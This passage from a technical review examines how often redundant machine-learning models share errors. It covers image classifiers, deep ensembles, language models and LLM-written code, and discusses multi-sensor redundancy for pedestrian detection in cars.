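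Doran and Reif also split a data set, training one convolutional network on each half of 60,000 handwritten digits and adding up the two networks' output scores. The networks reached 99.42% and 99.56% separately and 99.57% together, while a single network trained on all the images reached 99.58%. The pair was also slightly behind the single network at two other settings for numerical precision. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, cite earlier work by Nixon and colleagues, which also found that networks trained on random subsets did no better together than one network trained on everything.

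Random halves of a data set contain the same kinds of scene and have the same gaps. A separately collected set can differ more if a second team films other routes with other cameras and writes its own labelling rules. Producing such a set is expensive, and neither of these two experiments used one.

### Different architectures, similar errors

Researchers had already noticed the small effect of architecture on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs and the standard test for image classifiers in the 2010s. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) asked why years of testing on the same images had not led to more overfitting. They compared 66 classifiers, which form 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. This corresponds to an error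 consistency κ of about 0.6. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, two typical models would both be wrong on about 17% of images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

Mania and colleagues found that models from automated searches over training settings and architectures were also very similar. A developer who picks two good models from such a search should not expect them to fail on different images.

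The same 66 models appear in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), which measures how often a weaker model is right when a better one is wrong. This happened on less than 9% of the images for every pair of models, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. It became rarer as the gap in accuracy grew. A weaker backup of the same general kind could therefore correct the better model's errors on only a few percent of images, and only if the voter could detect when the backup was right.

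Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks on altered pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes. Networks from the same family had somewhat more similar errors on average, but the highest κ, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different families. That value is imprecise because it is based on only 160 line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining such networks may be less effective than desirable.

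Changing the type of algorithm makes errors differ more. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) work for insurers, who lose money when many models fail at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, they found that the errors of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. However, they trained on just 2,000 images and did not try to make the models accurate. The usual difficulty with this approach is that some kinds of model are weaker than others. In Machida's experiment with three very different kinds, the two weaker ones made the majority vote less accurate than the best model alone.

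### Training objective and pretraining

A training objective is the quantity that training is designed to minimise. In *supervised* learning, it measures how far the network's output is from a human label. In *contrastive* learning, the network learns to give matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, similar internal representations.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 models with a standard supervised network, ResNet-50. They sorted the models by how much their training differed from ResNet-50's: a new random start, other training settings, another architecture, another objective, or another and usually much larger data set. Disagreement with ResNet-50 rose in that order. Most of the models had accuracies of 74 to 78%, so the increase cannot be explained by pairing ResNet-50 with a much less accurate model, as it could in the example of the damaged network.

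ALIGN, a contrastive model and the partner trained most differently from ResNet-50, was right on 75.5% of images, and ResNet-50 was right on 76.5%. Together they were right on 83.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of images, but the combination was wrong on 16.6%. Not all of those are shared errors, because the combination also fails when only one network is wrong but it is the more confident one.

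Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that differently trained networks specialise. CLIP, another contrastive model, did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on animals and plants. Networks that differed only in architecture did not specialise by class in this way. A weak model could therefore be useful if its training was different enough. Combining ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that was only 63.3% accurate raised accuracy from ResNet-50's 76.2% to 77.7%.

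It is unclear how much of this comes from the objective rather than the data. Only two of the 82 models changed the objective alone, and the models that disagreed most with ResNet-50 tended to differ in both. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) suggests that a new objective may not be enough to make networks fail differently. The errors of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, overlapped with those of supervised networks as much as the errors within each group did.

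A more radical change of objective did separate errors. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used image generators such as Imagen to classify pictures by checking which label best accounted for each one. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ordinary classifiers made similar errors, while the generators' errors were closer to people's. But Imagen also learned from different data, so the change of objective may not fully explain the difference. Testing every label also takes far more computation than is normally available to a car's object detector.

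### Altered inputs

Feeding one network two versions of a picture takes less work than training a second network. On handwritten digits, Machida found that altering the inputs raised coverage from 98.91% to 99.58%, close to the 99.71% he got from different architectures. On traffic signs, as reported earlier, noise hardly changed which signs the network misread, so the benefit depends strongly on the task and the alteration.

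Doran and Reif took eleven images of the digit 8 that their network had misclassified and rotated each one through 360 degrees. At about 340 degrees, a turn of 20 degrees from upright, the network classified ten of them correctly. The result is of limited practical use because Doran and Reif knew which images had been misclassified and could look for an angle that helped, which a voter in operation cannot do.

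Another way to vary the input is to omit part of it. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices, each without one of the available variables. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among four models that had each lost a variable such as the number of households. The models still shared the variables that mattered most. Similarly, two pedestrian detectors that use different image crops will probably fail together if both rely on the same few pixels.

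### Penalising shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the overlap away. They trained two networks at the same time and added a penalty to the usual objective. If network j wrongly assigns image x to class c, the penalty for network i is

−log(1 − pᵢ(c | x)),

where pᵢ(c | x) is the probability that network i gives to the same wrong class. The penalty is near zero if that probability is small and grows without limit as it approaches 1. The same term applies with the networks exchanged. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary accuracy.

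The penalty only discourages networks from giving the same wrong answer. With more than two classes, network i can avoid the penalty by predicting a different wrong class, and both networks still fail.

On handwritten letters, a mild penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced ρ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the summed outputs by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. Among the images that the networks were least certain about, ρ fell from 0.44 to 0.07 for letters, but only from 0.33 to 0.21 for photographs. Raising λ to 200 for the letters brought ρ below 0.3, but the errors were still not independent, and the average accuracy of the two networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

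With five networks, the damage was more uneven:

| Training on letters | Mean ρ | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Together, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Together, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| Together, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |
| Independent errors, calculated | 0 | 91% | over 99.99% | 99.4% |

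The last row applies the usual formula to networks with 91% accuracy. The paper reports 96% for three independent networks out of five, but its own formula gives a different figure at the accuracy it states.

At λ = 100, one network stayed accurate and the other four became much less accurate. The accurate network's errors had fairly low correlations with those of the others, which lowered the mean, but the four worse networks often failed on the same letters. Reporting only the mean correlation of 0.43 in a safety case would make this result look like progress.

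Gottschalk and colleagues tried other penalties, some of which made training impossible to control. One penalty acted directly on the correlation of the errors and made that correlation negative, but it improved the combined results even less than the penalty described above. In these experiments, removing the correlation made the individual networks perform worse.

### Five views of one digit

Giving each network a different view reduced overlap the most. The researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits by five fixed angles, flattened each view into a picture, and trained five networks to read the digits, each from one angle. This is a simplified version of a car with several sensors, since all five pictures show the same simple shape and rely on the same physical kind of measurement.

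Without any penalty, the mean correlation was only 0.24. Individual networks classified 70 to 82% of the digits correctly, and summing their outputs raised accuracy to 89%. For letters, where all networks saw the same picture, summing had raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%. At least one of the five networks was right on 97% of the digits. If their errors were independent, this figure would be 99.9%, so all five still failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts.

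The penalty for shared errors brought no benefit here. It reduced ρ to 0.15 at λ = 100, but then at least one network was right on only 88% of the digits. The lower correlation in this test may also be partly due to the task's difficulty, because networks that are wrong on a quarter of all images can differ more in which images they get wrong than networks that are wrong on a tenth.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

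Larger pretrained models have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) trained six architectures to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, including two based on large models with quite different pretraining. All six misclassified the same 52 test images, which made up 3.25% of the test set and roughly three quarters of the best model's errors. No way of combining the six was significantly more accurate than the best model alone. When the researchers fitted voting weights, one model received 0.713 and two received zero.

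Six models that are wrong on the same 52 scans may have a common weakness, but the labels could also be wrong, or the scans might not show what the labels state. Someone would have to examine the scans to find out. Until then, 52 is an upper limit on the number of errors the models share because of their training.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families with different developers and designs. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so a model from another family helped only moderately. On one test of 20,001 questions, the 17 models had about as much variety as three independent voters. Weighted voting answered 86.70% correctly, compared with 86.29% for the best single model.

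Five of the 17 models belonged to one family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but was outvoted, often because related models made the same error. Bugaud tried giving each family a single vote. This corrected the vote on about a quarter of those questions but did slightly worse on the far more numerous easy ones, so by his breakdown overall accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Giving strong families extra weight turned this loss into a gain of 0.49 points.

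*Diversity Matters* (2026) describes the same problem mathematically. The more often all models except the best copy the same wrong answer, the closer the accuracy of a majority vote falls to the average accuracy of the weaker models. The paper proposes relying on the model whose output is most certain. This works if certainty goes with accuracy, but in the railway tunnel described earlier, the most confident network had found no track.

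The closest evidence for detectors in driving scenes is Nagao and Machida's comparison of pairs, described earlier, in which mixing architectures usually raised coverage.

Developers now often start from the same *backbone*, a large pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of features, and train only a small detector on top. If the backbone gives nearly the same features for a pedestrian in dark clothing as for an empty road, every detector built on it will have trouble telling them apart. The strength of this effect is still poorly measured. Li and colleagues examined models with a common pretrained base but compared average performance on different tasks, which cannot show whether two models fail on the same image. None of the studies above counts how often two road detectors with the same backbone miss the same pedestrian.

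### Why networks share errors

Some pictures contain too little information. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, no change to a network that uses only this picture will help. But difficult pictures explain only part of the overlap. If they explained all of it, people would fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a network built to imitate the visual system of primates. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.711 between the two networks, 0.331 between people, and only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The two networks' shared errors must therefore have come mostly from what they learned. With newer models and other distortions, *LAION-C* (2025) found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, so the difficulty of the picture probably plays a larger part in some tests.

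Networks learn *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in the training images without defining the object. If most pedestrians in a data set are on zebra crossings, a network may learn to expect them there and overlook someone who steps out between parked cars. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) proposed that all sufficiently flexible networks pick up the same shortcuts, and tested two predictions. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles changed its errors more than switching to a different architecture did. A vision transformer, which is a very flexible design, made errors more like those of ResNet-50 than like those of a network restricted to small patches of the image. These results are consistent with the proposed explanation but do not prove it.

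Wrong labels can also teach two networks the same mistake. Consistent errors, such as never marking people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, matter more than random ones. Using one large model to label the images for both networks has a similar effect. But shared labels are not always the main cause. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers still made similar judgements when they were given different sets of labels, and also when each was given a randomly chosen backbone.

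Each cause calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Changes that leave it in place | Change that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information in the picture | Any new network on the same picture | Another viewpoint or kind of sensor |
| A shortcut in the training data | New seed, similar architecture | Images in which the shortcut fails |
| A consistent labelling mistake | New seed, new architecture | Separate labelling with its own rules |
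| A situation missing from all data sets | Retraining on the same sources | Collecting that situation on purpose |
| A weakness of the shared backbone | A new detector on top | A backbone with other pretraining data |

Data sets collected separately can still have the same gaps. If two companies both film in dry weather around their own offices, neither data set will contain much snow.

An image that an attacker has crafted to fool one network often fools others too, even if their architectures differ. Gao and colleagues report that voting can improve the reliability of traffic-sign recognition under such attacks. But an attacker who knows all the versions can try to fool them together, so a failure rate measured on ordinary images does not cover deliberate attacks.

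### The dispute over deep ensembles

A developer builds a *deep ensemble* by training several networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, then averaging their output probabilities. The method is popular because it is simple and usually improves accuracy. Disagreement among the networks can also indicate an unfamiliar input, so an ensemble often estimates its uncertainty better than a single network does.

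Some studies find that a single larger network does as well in both respects with the same amount of computation. The MRI and question-answering results are consistent with this, even though those ensembles combined different architectures, which should have helped more than changing only the seed. On one of Bugaud's three tests, weighted voting by 17 models answered 64.02% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 64.25% correctly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show that combining models can help much more, but their largest gain came from models with very different pretraining, which the members of a deep ensemble do not have.

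Averaging can help even when errors overlap strongly, so neither side of this dispute needs errors to be independent. Some safety proposals nevertheless assume that they are. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends deep ensembles, which it says combine "outputs of models that make independent errors". This assumption was badly wrong in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, where the pairs that differed only in their random draw had a ρ of more than 0.7.

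In a safety claim, a developer can reasonably treat a deep ensemble as one version with a better output, rather than as several versions whose failure probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose two networks in an ensemble each miss 1% of pedestrians, and one repeats 70% of the other's misses. If either can trigger the brakes, together they miss 0.7%. A single larger network that misses 0.7% is as good in this respect and may raise fewer false alarms. A fair comparison gives both designs the same false-alarm rate and computing time.

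The uncertainty estimate needs to be tested separately, because if all members learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong answer and the ensemble will look certain. Ensembles designed to use less compute may be more exposed to this. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), all members use one frozen backbone and differ only in a small set of scaling factors and a final layer. The paper shows how far these factors move apart during training, but networks with different weights can still make very similar predictions, as Fort and colleagues found in earlier research cited by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

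### An order of choices

The evidence does not support a fixed ranking, since separate data helped little in one experiment and different pretraining helped a great deal in another. For a developer with a limited budget, this order seems sensible:

1. Improve the single network first, and inspect the dangerous inputs on which it still fails.
2. If the picture lacks the necessary information, add another view or sensor.
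3. Otherwise, train a second network with separately collected and labelled data, and start from a backbone with different pretraining.
4. Try a different objective or type of algorithm, provided the second network remains accurate enough to be useful.
5. Change the architecture and seed as well, because this costs little, but claim no benefit from it without a measurement.
6. Add a mild penalty for shared errors last, and check on new images that it reduces joint misses without making either network worse.

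Steps 3 and 4 can conflict with step 1. Dividing a limited data set between two networks may leave both worse than a single network trained on all of it, as it did for Doran and Reif. Training the second network on new data avoids that loss, but the developer should still check whether adding those images to the first network's training data would have helped more.

Several signs suggest that the diversity of a finished system is only nominal:

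- The networks have different names or suppliers but use the same public data set, labels or pretrained weights.
- The evidence describes differences in layers, seeds or weights and contains no count of shared errors.
- The correlation is low only because one network is much weaker.
- A new version increases disagreement, but all versions together still miss as many pedestrians as before.
- Networks that are supposed to be different fall into one group when someone sorts them by their errors.

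Bugaud ran the last check on the 17 vision-language models by clustering them using only their errors. The resulting groups largely matched the model families. An assessor can run the same check on the test results of any set of networks, without access to their code or training data.

Such a check would be useful for the railway system described earlier. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* uses three networks with clearly different architectures, but all three learned from the same 8,500 public images and additional pictures from one Norwegian line, with the same track masks and training objective. If the masks leave out part of the track at a certain type of switch, all three networks can learn to leave it out too, and their agreement would then raise the system's confidence in the wrong result.

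## Shared errors in language models and the code they write

Researchers have tested hundreds of language models, many from competing companies, on identical questions. These tests should show whether separate development by rivals is enough to make errors independent. The models also matter directly because developers use them to write software, and driving systems are starting to include models that process both images and text.

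### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, so the average agreement reported earlier (42% and 60%) does not come from a few near-copies.

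In a regression, agreement on shared errors among Hugging Face models was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two models of average accuracy did.

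This is a problem for a developer who needs accurate channels, but it does not prove that better models reach their answers in the same way. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their shared errors are on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible or the answer key may be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

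Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### When the majority is wrong

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

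If 15 models with these accuracies made independent errors, a majority would be right on more than 98% of the questions, so the weaker models do not explain the vote's poor result.

The 87% figure is harder to interpret, because Manrique and colleagues do not compare it with chance. With three wrong options, two failing models that chose at random would agree a third of the time, and when only one model fails, there is no other wrong answer to compare with its own. Some shared errors came from the test itself. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

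Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of any two models have correlation r. For questions with two possible answers, if each model is right with probability a, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With models that are 90% accurate and r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would get 3.5% of the questions wrong. With r = 0.78, they would get 7.3% wrong. The correlation r is between hidden scores and is usually higher than the error correlation ρ for the same results.

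Calculations of this kind can still underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1%). A calculation from all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%.

Pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong:

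| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each pair of models shares one error, so every pairwise measure is the same. But a system that needs only one correct model fails once in case 1 and never in case 2. A majority vote fails once in case 1 and three times in case 2. A developer with three or more channels therefore has to count the inputs on which all the channels fail, as well as those on which each pair fails.

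### Forecasts and estimates

Shared errors also occur when the answers are numbers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

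Spiro concludes that the three models act as a "single oracle with noise", but their error correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much they share. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have an error correlation of 1, because their errors depend only on what happens. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects the unpredictability of events. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared mistake.

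Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated shared error from random error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They had 15 open models answer 529 estimation questions, usually about 350 times each. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variance.

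Combining 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. If any two of N answers have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The correlation here is between the sizes of the errors, not between yes-or-no failures. For one model it was 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth 1.1 independent ones. For different models it was 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7.

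When the models could see each other's answers and revise their own, the spread within a team fell by 93% but the shared error did not change. A voter that treated this agreement as a sign of reliability would have reported higher confidence with no gain in accuracy. Removing 29 suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%, so wrong reference answers were not its main cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off, so larger reasoning models may do better.

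### Whether a different developer helps

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of model family on how similar two models' errors were. The models' average errors per question had a correlation of 0.833 within families and 0.825 across them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues did find an effect, but the two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs of models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, while Fortuna and Bertalanič had only 105 pairs and could easily have missed a modest effect. Kim and colleagues also measured how often models chose the same wrong option, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the size and direction of errors in numerical estimates.

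Chen likewise found that errors were only slightly more correlated within families than across them, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 and 0.38 on another.

A lower correlation may also do little to reduce shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, ρ also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

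The error rates were so high that many errors would have coincided by chance. For very reliable channels, nearly all joint failures come from correlation, so the same reduction in ρ would prevent about 28% of them. That is useful, but far less than the reduction by a factor of thousands that multiplying failure probabilities implies.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

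### Testing machine-written programs for independence

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026, tests whether programs written by language models fail independently. The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, or that had several valid outputs, which left 224. Each of twelve models then wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

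Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 tests of edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Programs first had to pass three basic tests, and 41% did not. 40% passed every test, and the other 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they are expected to share FᵢFⱼ/T failures. The researchers divided the excess over this number by its standard deviation to get a score, Z. Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests, where about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and 3.39 on edge cases.

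The score is higher on edge cases mostly because there are more tests, but the paper interprets the difference as stronger correlation. The score, Z, equals ρ√(T − 1), so it rises with the number of tests, T, even if the correlation, ρ, stays the same. A score of 2.04 on ten tests corresponds to a ρ of 0.68, and 3.39 on about 21 tests to roughly 0.77. Both values apply only to programs that fail at least one test.

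#### Redundancy effectiveness

The researchers then simulated majority votes of three and five programs. A vote counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem. *Redundancy effectiveness*, the measure mentioned earlier, is calculated as

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Suppose one of three programs passes all 30 tests and the other two fail one test each. The average reliability is 1/3, because only one of the three is fully correct. If the failures are independent, the two faulty programs fail the same test one time in 30, so the vote is fully correct about 97% of the time, and the possible gain over the average is 0.63. If they instead fail the same test half the time, the vote is fully correct half the time and the gain is 0.17. Redundancy effectiveness is then 0.17 /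 0.63, or about 0.26. To combine many sets of programs, the researchers divided the total gain by the total possible gain.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
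| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. The most effective pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 figure is puzzling, because only 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the other tests. Averaging by problem might explain some of the difference, but an assessor should recalculate the figure from the published data before relying on it.

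Stronger models had less correlated failures here, whereas Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models. The tasks may explain the difference. Weaker models often made the same simple programming mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and stronger models avoided them. In a multiple-choice test, two strong models that both answer a question wrongly can still choose the same tempting option.

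The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They used totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Different patterns of failure on a test set are therefore weak evidence that two programs have different faults.

### The task from 1986, with AI programmers

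Ron and colleagues' results can be compared more closely with those of human programmers, because the study reused Knight and Leveson's specification and also ran a million random tests. The table gives average failures per million inputs. The figures for independent failures and the last row are calculated from the published results, using the probability of failure per input rather than whether a program passed every test.

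| | Human-written versions, 1986 | AI-written versions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One version | About 700 | 387 |
| Majority vote of three | About 40 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 94% | 66% |

The AI-written versions were individually more reliable than the human-written ones but gained less from voting. Voting gave the human-written versions 94% of the possible gain, but it still failed about 40 times as often as it would have if the versions failed independently. For the AI-written versions, it failed more than 400 times as often. Redundancy effectiveness can show whether voting is worth the expense, but a high value does not justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities to estimate how often they fail together.

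The average of 131 combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three AI-written versions, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single version. Two or more versions failed together on only 429 inputs in total, so these sets must have failed on almost the same inputs.

A group of about 18 versions with the same fault would produce nearly this many failing sets. Ron and colleagues found clusters of shared failures across different agents and programming languages, and traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A developer who picks three versions at random has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a set in which voting fails to mask a shared fault.

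### Evidence that errors can complement each other

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. They marked each answer right or wrong, and the correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which they describe as partial complementarity. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose software supplied the correct answers.

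The least correlated pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would both be wrong on about 28% of the tasks, compared with 37% for Gemini alone and 19% if their errors were independent. About two thirds of all the models' errors were in arithmetic or rounding. Giving each model a calculator could prevent many of these errors, which might reduce the benefit of adding a second model.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence for choosing diverse models. It compares the 200 groups of models that are most diverse by its own measure with groups of similar capability. Majority votes of the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. On WorldSense, for example, they were wrong on 3.2% of questions, compared with 4.6% for the groups of similar capability. On the tenth,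 Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered.

### What carries over to a car

Many of these figures do not apply directly to pedestrian detection. The models in each test received the same text, whereas a car can give its channels different cameras or kinds of sensor. Many of the language models were wrong on 10 to 60% of questions, so their correlations are weak evidence about channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands. The models' tendency to choose the same wrong option also has no counterpart when the only choice is whether to brake, because there is only one wrong option.

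The causes of shared errors may differ too. Spiro suggests that language models share errors because of overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. Carmakers can record their own driving data, which may reduce the overlap, although public data sets and shared backbones can bring it back. Bugaud's vision-language models are closer to perception systems, although they answered questions about photographs rather than detecting hazards in time to stop. For 95.06% of the questions, at least one of the 17 models was right, but voting achieved less than 5% of the possible improvement over the best model.

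The results on machine-written code apply more directly, because a car also needs conventional software for its voter and emergency controls. A developer who wants several AI-written versions should use different models and compare the combined system with the best single program. Asking one model for three programs produces more code to check, but probably much less protection than three programs that fail independently would give.

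Using one model to check another poses a related risk. When Kim and colleagues graded language models against another model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because shared errors counted as correct. Similarly, if a large model labels road images and misses the same objects as a car's networks, its labels could hide those misses.

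## Using different kinds of sensor

The language models in these tests all read the same questions, and most of the image networks described earlier learned from the same kind of picture. A car can instead give its channels different physical measurements. If a camera image contains too little information to reveal a pedestrian, a second network using the same image will not find her either, but a radar might.

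### What each sensor measures

A camera records visible light in colour and fine detail, so it is the best sensor for reading signs or telling a person from a post, but software has to estimate distance from the image. Lidar usually measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which take a third of a microsecond to make the round trip to an object 50 metres away. Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz in cars, and measures both distance and how fast an object is approaching. Its wavelength of about four millimetres is hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. But its picture of the scene is coarse, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car does.

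*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the conditions that degrade each sensor. The table adds some basic physics to the paper's list.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Little signal | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun, headlights | Saturated image | Possible detector overload | No effect |
| Fog | Low contrast | Shorter range, false returns | Little effect |
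| Rain, spray | Drops on the lens, low contrast | Shorter range, false returns | Weaker signal through a wet cover |
| Dark, absorbent clothing | Low contrast at night | Weak reflection | Little effect |
| Guardrails, parked cars | Little effect unless they hide the person | Little effect unless they hide the person | Strong echoes that can mask a person |
| Dirt or ice on the cover | Blind spots | Blind spots | Weaker signal |

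Fog can impair two quite different sensors at once. In the simple model that Possenti and colleagues use to simulate fog, the strength of a lidar return from distance r is multiplied by exp(−2σr), where σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, the return from a pedestrian 50 metres away has 2% of its strength in clear air. A camera's contrast is multiplied by exp(−σr), which reduces it to 14% of its clear-air value at the same distance. The model is too crude to predict detection range, but σ is in both formulas, so thicker fog makes both sensors worse.

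### Why different physics helps

Darkness raises the difficulty function θ for a camera but not for a radar. An engineer knows this before collecting any data and can check it on a test track. The engineer has no similar reason to expect a network with a new random seed to succeed where the first one fails, and the measurements described earlier suggest that it often will not. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* notes that its high error correlations do not carry over directly to combinations of camera, lidar and radar, but it also warns against assuming that those sensors fail independently.

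*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that different sensors can fail differently even under the same conditions. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera misses real objects while the lidar reports objects that aren't there. The argument is only partly convincing, because lidar also loses range in fog and can then miss the same pedestrian as the camera.

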